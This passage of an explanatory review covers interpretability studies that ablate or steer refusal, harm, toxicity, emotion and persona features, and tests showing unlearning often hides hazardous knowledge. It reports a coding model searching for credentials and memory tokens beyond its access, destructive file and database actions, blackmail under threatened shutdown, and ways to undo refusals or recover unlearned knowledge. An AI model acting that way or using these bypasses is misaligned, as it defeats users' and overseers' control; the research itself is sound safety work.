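The middle-layer ablation eliminated 67 refusals in Llama and 69 in OLMo2. Mohammad and Bayazıt were testing whether the harm direction influences refusal, so the drop supported their hypothesis. Anyone who had expected the ablation to make the model safer would see the drop as a reversal in behaviour.

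Compensation is a poor explanation for this drop of about 34 percentage points, because it would restore refusals and make the drop smaller. It may still have hidden part of the ablation's effect. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that some features involved in refusal stay inactive until others are suppressed, which makes this plausible. Measuring the harm signal in later layers after the ablation would show whether the signal recovers.

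The more serious doubt is that some or all of the "harm" direction may represent the coming refusal. Mohammad and Bayazıt found it by contrasting harmful prompts with safe ones at the last token of the prompt, and Chua and colleagues used nearly the same contrast, at a similar position, to find the refusal direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt also ablated their direction in the middle layers, near the depth where the two directions overlap most in Llama. If it does represent refusal, the result shows only that removing a refusal signal reduces refusals.

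A detector built on these directions achieved average F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86.3 for Llama and 89.3 for OLMo2 across eight benchmarks. These scores don't establish whether the directions represent harmfulness or upcoming refusal. Because the models refuse harmful prompts, a signal of upcoming refusal would also detect them.

Researchers could distinguish the two readings by testing harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. A direction that represents harm should be active on the former and inactive on the latter. Researchers could also ask the ablated model whether a request is harmful. If it still classifies harmful requests as harmful but no longer refuses them, the ablation has probably removed refusal and left the recognition of harm intact.

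The experiment also had no matched random control, so general disruption may account for some of the drop, although the small effects in early and late layers suggest that this contribution was not large. Without such a control, the apparent effect of a harm direction can be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson reports that steering along a harm direction seemed to flip 23% of Llama's judgements, but the effect disappeared in a later test that matched the size of the intervention and included random directions.

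Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean that the model gives more harmful help. Fifty tokens often cover only the opening of an answer, and Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that the classifier may be inconsistent on ambiguous responses. In another model, most of the responses that lost their usual refusal were warnings.

### Neurons that control how a refusal is worded

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the MLP neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B. They scored each response at its first token as the average logit of words that usually open a refusal minus that of words that usually open a compliant answer. Ablating 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons reduced this gap by 57% on 200 prompts not used to find the neurons. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

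The full responses changed much less than one would expect from the gap. The ablation altered the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied only three times, always with disclaimers. In 296 cases (57%), it replaced its stock refusal with a warning, for example that the request was illegal and unethical. Another 96 responses (18%) were too hedged to classify.

Self-repair explains very little of this. Liu and colleagues predicted from the neurons' direct contributions that the ablation would lower a linear version of the refusal score by 38.5, and they measured a fall of 37.9, so later parts of the model restored less than 2% of the loss. This may be partly because the neurons sit in the last fifth of the network, where few layers remain to respond. In Llama-3.2-3B, a similar ablation had an effect 11 to 37% larger than predicted, so the later layers added to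 the damage.

The best explanation is that the model has two redundant ways of declining and that the neurons' label is too broad. The neurons control the wording of the stock refusal, while the other way of declining survived the ablation of 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues believe that this second route comes from pretraining and runs mainly outside the MLP neurons. Researchers could test whether it is always active or only a backup by comparing the activity behind the warnings before and after the ablation. That activity should rise if the route is a backup and stay about the same if it was active all along.

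One result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the rest. Liu and colleagues report that the same kind of ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. At the compliance rate in the larger test, even one case in 14 would be unusual. The most likely reason is that the smaller test counted warnings as compliance, but Liu and colleagues do not say so. Classifying those 14 responses with the categories from the larger test would show whether this is the reason.

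Ablating the 50 neurons also caused a small reversal in behaviour. On seven of 17 prompts about suicide, the model went from giving an unclear response to refusing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some of the neurons softening the model's phrasing on the topic. They found that the neurons most important for suicide prompts overlap by only 66% with the general refusal neurons, and that the most important general neuron did not rank among the top 500 for suicide.

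If they are right, the label "refusal neuron" is wrong for some of these neurons on these prompts. But 17 prompts is a small sample. The suicide-specific neurons might instead have become more active after the ablation, which would be compensation. Recording their activity would distinguish between these explanations. Testing more prompts, with several responses to each, would show whether the shift exceeds the ordinary variation between responses.

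Liu and colleagues found a clearer case of a wrong label in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. When they ablated neurons associated with writing code, the model produced more code. They conclude that these neurons suppress the model's pretrained tendency to write code, so the neurons' activity on coding prompts had given a misleading idea of what they do.

The architecture can also prevent an ablation from having any effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the score stayed the same however many candidate refusal neurons the researchers removed. They attribute this to an extra normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies after the MLP. In Gemma-3-4B, the gap fell by 39%. If the normalisation is responsible, holding its scale fixed during the ablation should reveal an effect in Gemma-2. If the score still did not change, that would suggest that refusal in this model depends on other components.

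### Removing a pain direction with little distress to remove

A null result can also occur because the behaviour was absent from the start. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They contrasted descriptions of painful situations with controls such as fear, anger and ordinary bodily sensations. The direction they found responds to insults and other hostility aimed at the model, but not to a user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues do not claim that the models feel pain.

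Researchers removed the pain direction from 25 models and replayed 100 hostile conversations to test what the direction does. They also tried removing a larger subspace built from several pain directions. Measurements confirmed that their two most reliable methods reduced the signal to zero or close to it. The replies stayed essentially the same in 24 of the 25 models.

The exception was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. When told that it thinks and feels nothing, it replied that it was glad the user was "enjoying the humor". Such replies appeared in none of the 100 conversations with the intact model, and in none when the researchers removed a fear, negative-emotion or random direction. They appeared in 17 when the researchers removed their main pain direction, and in 26 when they also removed a second version of it. The pain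 direction therefore affects this model's replies, but not in a way that its label would suggest.

For the other 24 models, Tagliabue and colleagues point to a floor effect, meaning that removing a possible cause of a behaviour cannot reduce it if it is already absent. The intact models showed no distress on neutral prompts, and in the hostile conversations they mostly agreed with the user or recited that AI has no human feelings.

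Steering results support this reading, because adding the pain direction changed behaviour. A fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that does nothing. It chose deletion in 0% of trials without steering, 13% with a random direction and 75% with the pain direction. The pain direction is also active in hostile conversations without steering, but the model chose the harmful button there in none of 560 choices, so an ablation would have had no harmful choices to prevent.

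Compensation is still possible, because other directions could take over when the pain direction is removed. Removing it together with the fear or negative-emotion direction also changed nothing, but that test has the same floor effect. A better experiment would start from conversations in which the intact model visibly expresses distress and then remove the pain direction. If the distress persisted, redundancy or a mislabeled direction would become the more likely explanation.

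Ablating a feature can also have no effect because the feature was inactive to begin with. In the same study, Tagliabue and colleagues examined existing SAE features in three models before building their own direction. Of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one was active on their sentences, and only in a few comparisons. Yet all three models completed all 20 physical-pain sentences with "Pain", so the information was present somewhere. A researcher who trusted the label and ablated an inactive feature might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use information about pain. Checking whether the feature is active on the test prompts is enough to catch this mistake.

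### Toxicity features that work as labelled

Removing a harm-related feature can also have the effect its label suggests. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find features that activate on profane and derogatory words in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They had the models continue 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1 with a classifier.

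Ablating the features lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, with little loss of fluency. These reductions are moderate, and training on pairs of toxic and harmless text worked better for both models.

Steering against a toxicity feature had larger effects. In GPT-2, it brought toxicity close to zero at the highest strengths, but nearly all the text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, 2.5, while its fluency stayed fairly stable in most settings. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little even at that strength. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma, each on a single test.

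The larger effect of steering doesn't mean that ablation missed most of what the features do. Goyal and colleagues subtracted up to 2.5 times a feature's maximum activation, and in their simplest method they did so at every token. The two features they plotted were active less than 0.5% of the time, so on nearly every token this method subtracted a feature that wasn't active, which is the overshoot described earlier. For this method, they also reported only the feature that reduced toxicity most, so the results look better than they would for a typical feature.

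Redundancy in the SAE also reduces the effect here. A wider SAE, with 65,000 features instead of 16,000, splits a broad concept such as toxicity into several narrower features. Steering with the best single feature from the wider SAE left Gemma's toxicity 0.062 higher on average than with the narrower one. Combining the layer's toxicity features shrank the difference to 0.01. The model was the same throughout, so neither backup parts nor self-repair can explain the gap. A weak result from ablating one SAE feature may therefore mean only that the SAE has divided the concept among several features. Ablating them together is a simple way to check.

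Toxicity features probably behave as expected because they appear to promote offensive words directly, and because the test prompts were unfinished sentences for the model to complete, which gave it no request to refuse. Steering against the features also reduced toxicity in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, by up to 0.19 from a starting value of 0.31. That model could still explain why slurs are harmful, although it sometimes garbled or censored the words.

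If a chat model also uses these features to recognise abusive requests, removing them could make its language less toxic but also make it refuse less often. Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability but not refusal, so their results do not rule this out. Measuring both toxicity and refusal rate after the same ablation would show whether a feature has both roles.

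## Developers' studies of features in Claude and GPT models

Anthropic has found features in one of its models that seem both to prompt a risky action and to trigger a refusal of it. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of it covers coding sessions in which the model broke rules or took risks to finish a user's task. Strongly amplifying the features associated with such actions often made the actions less common, although one would expect the opposite.

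### Two ways to stop a search for credentials

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model wrote that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the process supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off during the session and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

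The researchers had the model continue this transcript many times while they steered the feature up or down. Subtracting the feature made the model search for credentials less, because it no longer considered inspecting the process and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. This happened at steering strengths well below those that made the text incoherent, so general damage doesn't explain it.

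Only amplification, not removal, had the opposite of the expected effect. However, negative steering only roughly approximates removal because it can overshoot.

Steering in either direction reduced the same behaviour, which a linear response cannot explain. Anthropic also mentions, without giving data, other settings in which moderate amplification made a misaligned action more common and stronger amplification made it less common as refusals replaced it.

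### The dual-role explanation

Anthropic suggests that these features represent both a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. In this account, a weak signal makes the action more salient and so more likely, while a strong signal also activates a circuit for guilt or refusal, which overrides the action.

The direct evidence for the negative judgement comes from comparing the "unsafe and risky code" feature with emotion vectors, which are directions for emotions such as anger or calm. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent negative, highly aroused states. The top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero, so the resemblance is probably real. But it is slight, and it does not show that the shared part causes the refusals.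 Researchers could test this by removing the emotional component from the feature's vector and steering with what remains. If the explanation is right, refusals should become rarer.

The steering method is another possible explanation. It adds the vector at every token, which also marks harmless parts of the conversation as unsafe, so the model may refuse because the whole task looks dangerous. Amplifying the feature only where it is already active would help distinguish between the two explanations.

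If the dual-role explanation is correct, removing a feature that is already strongly active could make the bad action more common. This is an inference, and Anthropic does not report testing it. The following invented numbers illustrate how the rate of the action could depend on the feature's strength.

| Feature strength | Rate of the bad action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 5% |

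Removing the feature lowers the rate from 40% to 10% when its normal strength is 1, but raises the rate from 5% to 10% when its normal strength is 3. In the second case, weakening the feature to 1 would be worse than removing it, because the rate would rise to 40%.

The credential session could not have shown this reversal. Anthropic studied that session because the model had searched for credentials, so the feature was evidently too weak there to trigger a refusal. A reversal is more likely when the feature is removed in sessions where it is strongly active and the model refuses without steering.

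### Emotions and destructive actions

The same system card describes a broader experiment on destructive actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The actions included deleting files the user had not asked to delete, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers took real transcripts from internal use, cut each one just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there. The model was generally less likely to take the step if it first deliberated in a thinking block, a passage of reasoning that precedes its reply or action.

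The researchers then steered with many candidate vectors. They had built the emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters feeling each emotion, and a set of persona vectors from the activations of models told to act out different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
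| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

Unsteered transcripts showed a matching pattern. The steps before a destructive action had more activity along the positive-emotion vectors, and less along the negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors, than moments in similar sessions when the model paused to think.

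Anthropic suspects that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once and negative emotion pushes it to stop and think, much as people in a bad mood may ruminate and feel less able to act. The steering results fit this account but do not prove it. A direct test would repeat the steering with the thinking blocks disabled. If deliberation is responsible, most of the effect on destructive actions should disappear.

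These results suggest that dampening frustration or paranoia in a coding agent could make it more destructive, because it would pause less often. This effect would not involve compensation. However, Anthropic measured each effect as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from subtracting the vector.

Anthropic ran these experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which destructive behaviour was more pronounced, and it believes such behaviour is much rarer and less severe in the final version. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a feature that encouraged caution in the tested version might have a different effect in the released one.

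### Similar labels, different effects

Amplifying features for negative emotion does not always make a model more careful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one of the features made it resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect.

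The open-weight model Gemma 3 12B chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on a similar prompt. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that moving the model along a direction from calm to desperate changed how often it chose blackmail. The direction that tracked the decision itself was more visible inside the model, but standard methods had little success steering the model with it.

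The Haiku features activated on similar texts and promoted similar tokens, which are the usual measures for comparing features. They differed in their connections to later features. The effective one connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

A simpler example from the same work shows how this can produce a misleading null result. Two features seemed to represent green, and both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", and inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature feeds into features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Inhibiting it had no effect in the first test because the model was not using it to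 answer, not because something compensated for its loss.

To test how well labels predict effects, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. Adding information about downstream connections improved the score to 0.381. The sample is small, but the results give little reason to rely on a feature's apparent meaning to predict the effect of removing it.

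Dampening a representation can also have roughly the effect a developer wants. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers steered a version of Mythos 5 away from representations of being graded, using the same method they used to inhibit evaluation awareness. On coding tasks, the model became less likely to advertise its own good conduct, announce that it was following instructions, or flag minor decisions as judgement calls. The researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies, but they quantified effects only on these habits and the model's training reward, so smaller side effects are possible.

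### How stated harmful intent changes an answer

The drop in multiple-choice accuracy mentioned earlier, from 100% to 48.1% (close to guessing with two options), comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Researchers put 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then repeated them with an added statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

The model still represented which answer was correct, since a feature that marks the correct answer was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. However, the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward were often attending to the wrong one. No late component reversed a choice the model had already made.

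To choose where to attend, a head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. Each vector is roughly a sum of features, so the attention score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current position, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier position, and the weight wᵢⱼ determines whether that pair raises or lowers attention. Normally a query feature meaning "an answer is needed" pairs with the "correct answer" key feature and raises attention to the correct option. When the user states a harmful purpose, the query also includes a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This feature pairs with harm-detection features in the keys and lowers attention to the options where they are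 active. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

Subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which supports the proposed mechanism.

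On the harm-detection side, reducing the identified harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. An example with invented attention scores shows how the same mechanism can produce both results.

| Condition | Correct option | Wrong option | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 3 | 1 | Correct |
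| Harmful intent stated | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Wrong |
| Refusal feature removed | 3 | 1 | Correct |
| One harm feature reduced on the correct option | 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| Harm signal increased on the wrong option | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Correct |

Anthropic's possible explanations for why the intervention in the fourth row fails include that other harm features still supply most of the penalty and that its tools miss part of the harm signal. Either would mean the removal was incomplete, which would explain the failure without a backup that switches on afterwards.

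The last row corresponds to a real result. Strengthening a harm-detection feature made the model more likely to give the correct answer to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, which is not what the feature's label would lead one to expect. The effect depended on where the researchers strengthened the feature, because the attention heads compare the answer options with each other.

Before post-training, the model answered every question correctly, even when the user stated harmful intent. Post-training therefore either created the mechanism or applied an existing one to these questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

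### Features that hold down misalignment

OpenAI's researchers looked for features that weaken when a model becomes misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, makes it malicious on unrelated topics. The researchers produced this effect in GPT-4o and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after the training.

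The researchers first examined the features whose activity increased most. They named the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. As the label suggests, adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The researchers added each feature to the misaligned models at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the residual stream. Several made the models behave well again. Many of the most effective features relate to answering questions or giving practical advice.

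Adding the feature that had weakened most worked best. The researchers call it the "assistant persona" feature, and it is especially active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Adding it reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model they tested, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. The other features that restored good behaviour all made the models less coherent.

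Subtracting many of these features from the original GPT-4o, by contrast, did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features cause misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

This is expected if the toxic persona is inactive in the original model, because the assistant features then have nothing to suppress. A researcher who ablated the assistant persona only in the original GPT-4o could wrongly conclude that it does not affect safety.

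Redundancy could also explain the weak effect, since several assistant features may have the same function and the experiment subtracted them one at a time. Or the steering may have been stronger than the feature's normal activity, so that adding the feature showed the effect of an exaggerated assistant persona more than the feature's usual role. Subtracting several assistant features together would test for redundancy. Subtracting one while slightly amplifying the toxic persona would show whether that feature was suppressing the persona.

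In the earlier study, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Assistant features could have been protecting against misalignment at that stage. But the score counts only answers above a severity threshold, so a gradual change could also have left it at zero.

### Gate features and a misleading use of "ablation"

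*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a similar suppression in an open-weight model, Gemma3-27B. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Its answer was sometimes yes after an injection, but never in the control trials without one.

The researchers attribute the default "no" to features in the later layers, called gates, which are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes". When the researchers disabled the evidence carriers during an injection, the leading gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 in the six examples they show.

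They also report that "ablating" the gates lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Ablation here meant resetting each gate to its value without an injection. The injection had been suppressing the gates, so the reset made them more active, and the drop in detection does not show that the gates help the model detect injections. As on the dose scale, the replacement value determined whether the intervention weakened or strengthened the signal.

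The opposite intervention better indicates what removing the gates would do. When the researchers set the gates to their values from runs with an injection, but used prompts without one, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

The researchers had chosen the gates by direct effect, taking the 200 features that wrote most strongly towards "no". They also tested the 200 that wrote most strongly towards "yes", but ablating those, unlike ablating the gates, made no meaningful difference to detection. A strong direct effect therefore did not guarantee that ablating the features would change detection.

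Refusal also suppresses these reports. With a weaker injection, removing the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. The gates still responded to injections the same way after this removal, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that removing refusal weakens this denial.

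### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can repeat the gate experiments because the model's weights, the tool that splits its activity into features, and the experimental code are public. They can't repeat the Claude and GPT-4o studies because they lack the weights and SAEs needed to steer the "unsafe and risky code" feature, look for others like it, or test whether the assistant persona protects GPT-4o in the way OpenAI proposes. For Mythos Preview, they also lack the transcripts and the version of the model that Anthropic tested.

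Anyone with access to a chat model can check some of the behaviour by asking it two-choice questions with and without a statement of harmful intent and seeing whether its accuracy falls. A fall would confirm the behaviour but not the attention mechanism behind it.

Emergent misalignment is easier for outside researchers to study because it also occurs in small open models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Researchers could look for assistant features in such a model, remove them one at a time and then together, and measure whether misalignment rises.

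## Tests on models trained to forget

A chat model that refuses dangerous requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them. Some developers try to remove that knowledge with further training, called unlearning, which costs far less than training a new model without the dangerous material.

A model that has "unlearned" something may no longer show the knowledge in ordinary use, or its weights may no longer contain it. If people can use the model only through a company's service, the first kind of unlearning may be enough. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can edit or retrain the model, and knowledge that was only hidden may come back.

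Researchers usually use a multiple-choice exam to check whether a model has forgotten a subject. One standard exam is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%. They also give the model a general exam such as MMLU to see whether it kept its other abilities.

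A low exam score is consistent with both meanings of the claim. In the earlier notation, knowledge that is active with strength f adds df to the right answer, and a suppressor subtracts sf. Erasing the knowledge reduces d to zero. Training could instead leave d unchanged and raise s until it equals d, which would lower the score just as much. Such a suppressor would be active whenever the dangerous subject came up, so a researcher who named features by the texts that activate them might label it "hazardous knowledge". Ablating it would raise the score, which would look like a reversal.

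Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because masking can make a part of the model that stores a fact look irrelevant when they ablate it.

### Low scores with the right answer still ranked first

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it on November 23. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the study's figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

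The cybersecurity part of WMDP has 1,987 questions. The model usually answers by picking a letter, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% in this format. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

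An example with invented scores shows how both results can be true. Suppose that before unlearning, the correct answer scores 5 and the three wrong answers score 2, 1 and 1. A suppressor then subtracts 4 from the score of every answer on the subject, leaving 1, −2, −3 and −3. The model is now much less likely to write the correct answer, but that answer still leads by 3 points. If unlearning has also disturbed the step that turns the highest-scoring answer into a letter, the model's answer on the usual exam will look like a guess.

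The count of 14 probably understates how many models kept the knowledge. In models made with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first only 32 to 47% of the time. That is less than half, so these models are not among the 14 if the researchers used the same questions for both measurements. But unlearning had shifted these models' internal activity on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the correct answer ranked first 72 to 84% of the time.

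This is strong evidence because the edit removed one direction, shared by all the questions, and added nothing. That direction could hardly contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model.

Another experiment restored individual neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This evidence is a little weaker, because the restored neurons might bring back some of the missing information. Still, it suggests that the change responsible for many wrong answers can be very small.

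### Disrupting the subject and blocking the answer

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning hides knowledge. In some models, cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that scrambles the computation. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears. Here the trigger is the subject of cybersecurity. 凤凰网 reports that the methods that looked most successful on the usual exam work this way, so a developer who chose a method by its exam score would tend to choose one that works like a backdoor.

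Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) block the answer near the output. In these models, the correct answer seems to emerge partway through the layers before late layers suppress it. Neurons that are normally active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active with TAR.

The late blocking resembles the suppressors in GPT-2 small, which also suppress an answer that earlier layers have produced. Those suppressors came from ordinary pretraining, while unlearning created or strengthened the late blocking. Neither is self-repair in the strict sense, because both occur without ablation. Researchers use ablation to find out what the training did.

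An older method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), also disrupts the model. It changes activations on harmful prompts and tries to preserve them on others. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai found that RMU fills the residual stream with junk on hazardous subjects. Removing one direction cleared most of the junk, made the model coherent on these subjects again, and recovered a large part of its hazardous knowledge. The rest stayed inaccessible, which they attribute to a second, deeper mechanism. That mechanism could be real removal or suppression that the edit did not reach.

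### Removing refusal, and removing the disruption

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily restore knowledge it was trained to forget. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests this in six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different method to forget hazardous biology. Only one version, made with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, had a refusal direction that could be cleanly removed. Removing it cut refusals from 98% to zero, but the biology score did not recover, and the measurements rule out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

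Someone who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. A second test on the same model removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted its activity on biology text, and the score rose from 34.3% to 57.9%. The original model had scored 73.2%, so the edit closed 61% of the gap:

share of gap closed = (score after edit − score before edit) / (original score − score before edit)

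Removing random directions, or a comparison direction built the same way, caused no significant recovery. Scores on general knowledge also stayed flat, so the edit did not just make the model better at answering test questions in general.

A third test trained all six versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the biology scores for the four versions in which removing the direction had an effect. (The starting scores in the two experiments differ by at most 0.3 points.)

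| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Direction removed | Gap closed by removal | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% | 69.5% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% | 57.8% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% | 49.3% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% | 40.4% |

Training on school mathematics brought the RMU model's biology score back to within four points of the original, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. School mathematics contains no virology, so the training could not have taught the model this biology. Unlearning had evidently left most of the knowledge in this model and suppressed it through a change that unrelated training undid. The result for a fifth method, GradDiff, is less clear. Its biology score doubled to 54.1%, but its general score also rose by about 30 points, so the training may only have repaired a badly damaged model.

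The exam also overstates how much knowledge the models recovered. When the RMU and ILU-RMU models explained answers that had changed from wrong to right, the explanation supported the answer in only 40% and 47% of cases. In the rest, it contradicted the answer or was irrelevant to it. Part of this is lasting damage from unlearning, because even when the answer had been right throughout, the explanation supported it only 60 to 63% of the time. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the input, so its 64% score is weak evidence of usable knowledge. The samples were small, but they show that a recovered score can mislead in the same way as a low one.

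### Why training may silence a feature without deleting it

Deleting one piece of knowledge can damage another that shares the same internal directions. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace every contribution. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then rebuilds them, so the features have to overlap. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis, and trained the network to stop rebuilding B while still rebuilding the other 15.

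If ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, deleting B's direction leaves this fraction of A's squared length:

1 − ρ²

Deleting B's direction leaves three quarters of A's signal at ρ = −0.5 and none at ρ = −1, where the two directions are exactly opposite. In 30 such networks, this deletion more than doubled the error in reporting A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, while silencing B at the output left A's error unchanged. A less direct linear edit can delete B and preserve A unless the directions are exactly opposite, but it must amplify some signals by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 times at ρ = −0.9.

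The network's output for B is a sum, set to zero if it is negative:

output = max(0, qm + b)

Here m is the strength of B in the input, q is how strongly B raises its own score, and b is a fixed offset called the bias. If q = 1 and m = 0.6 (again, invented values), a bias of −0.1 gives an output of 0.5. If training lowers the bias to −1.2, the sum is −0.6 and the output is zero, although B still raises the sum as much as before. The researchers examined 100 networks with opposed features, and q was still positive after suppression in all of them.

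Restoring only the original bias raised the ROC-AUC for detecting B from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. The recovery was partial. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the output detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

The researchers also tried replacing the negative sum with its absolute value, which makes the output larger without recovering anything. In the example, B alone now gives an output of 0.6, but A alone gives a sum of −0.6 − 1.2 = −1.8 and so an output of 1.8. The output is highest when B is absent, and the ROC-AUC falls to 0.159. The edit would have looked successful in a test that used only inputs containing B.

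In these experiments the researchers had frozen the compressing part of the network, which guaranteed that B's representation would survive. When they let that part learn as fast as the rest, B's contribution shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear detector's score on the four compressed numbers also fell almost to chance, from 0.867 to 0.511.

Training only the other outputs, with no penalty on B, could also weaken B. Features that share space interfere with each other, so shrinking B reduces errors in the features that the network still has to output. The outcome of training depends on which parts of the network can change. A more flexible detector could still find traces of a representation that another detector misses.

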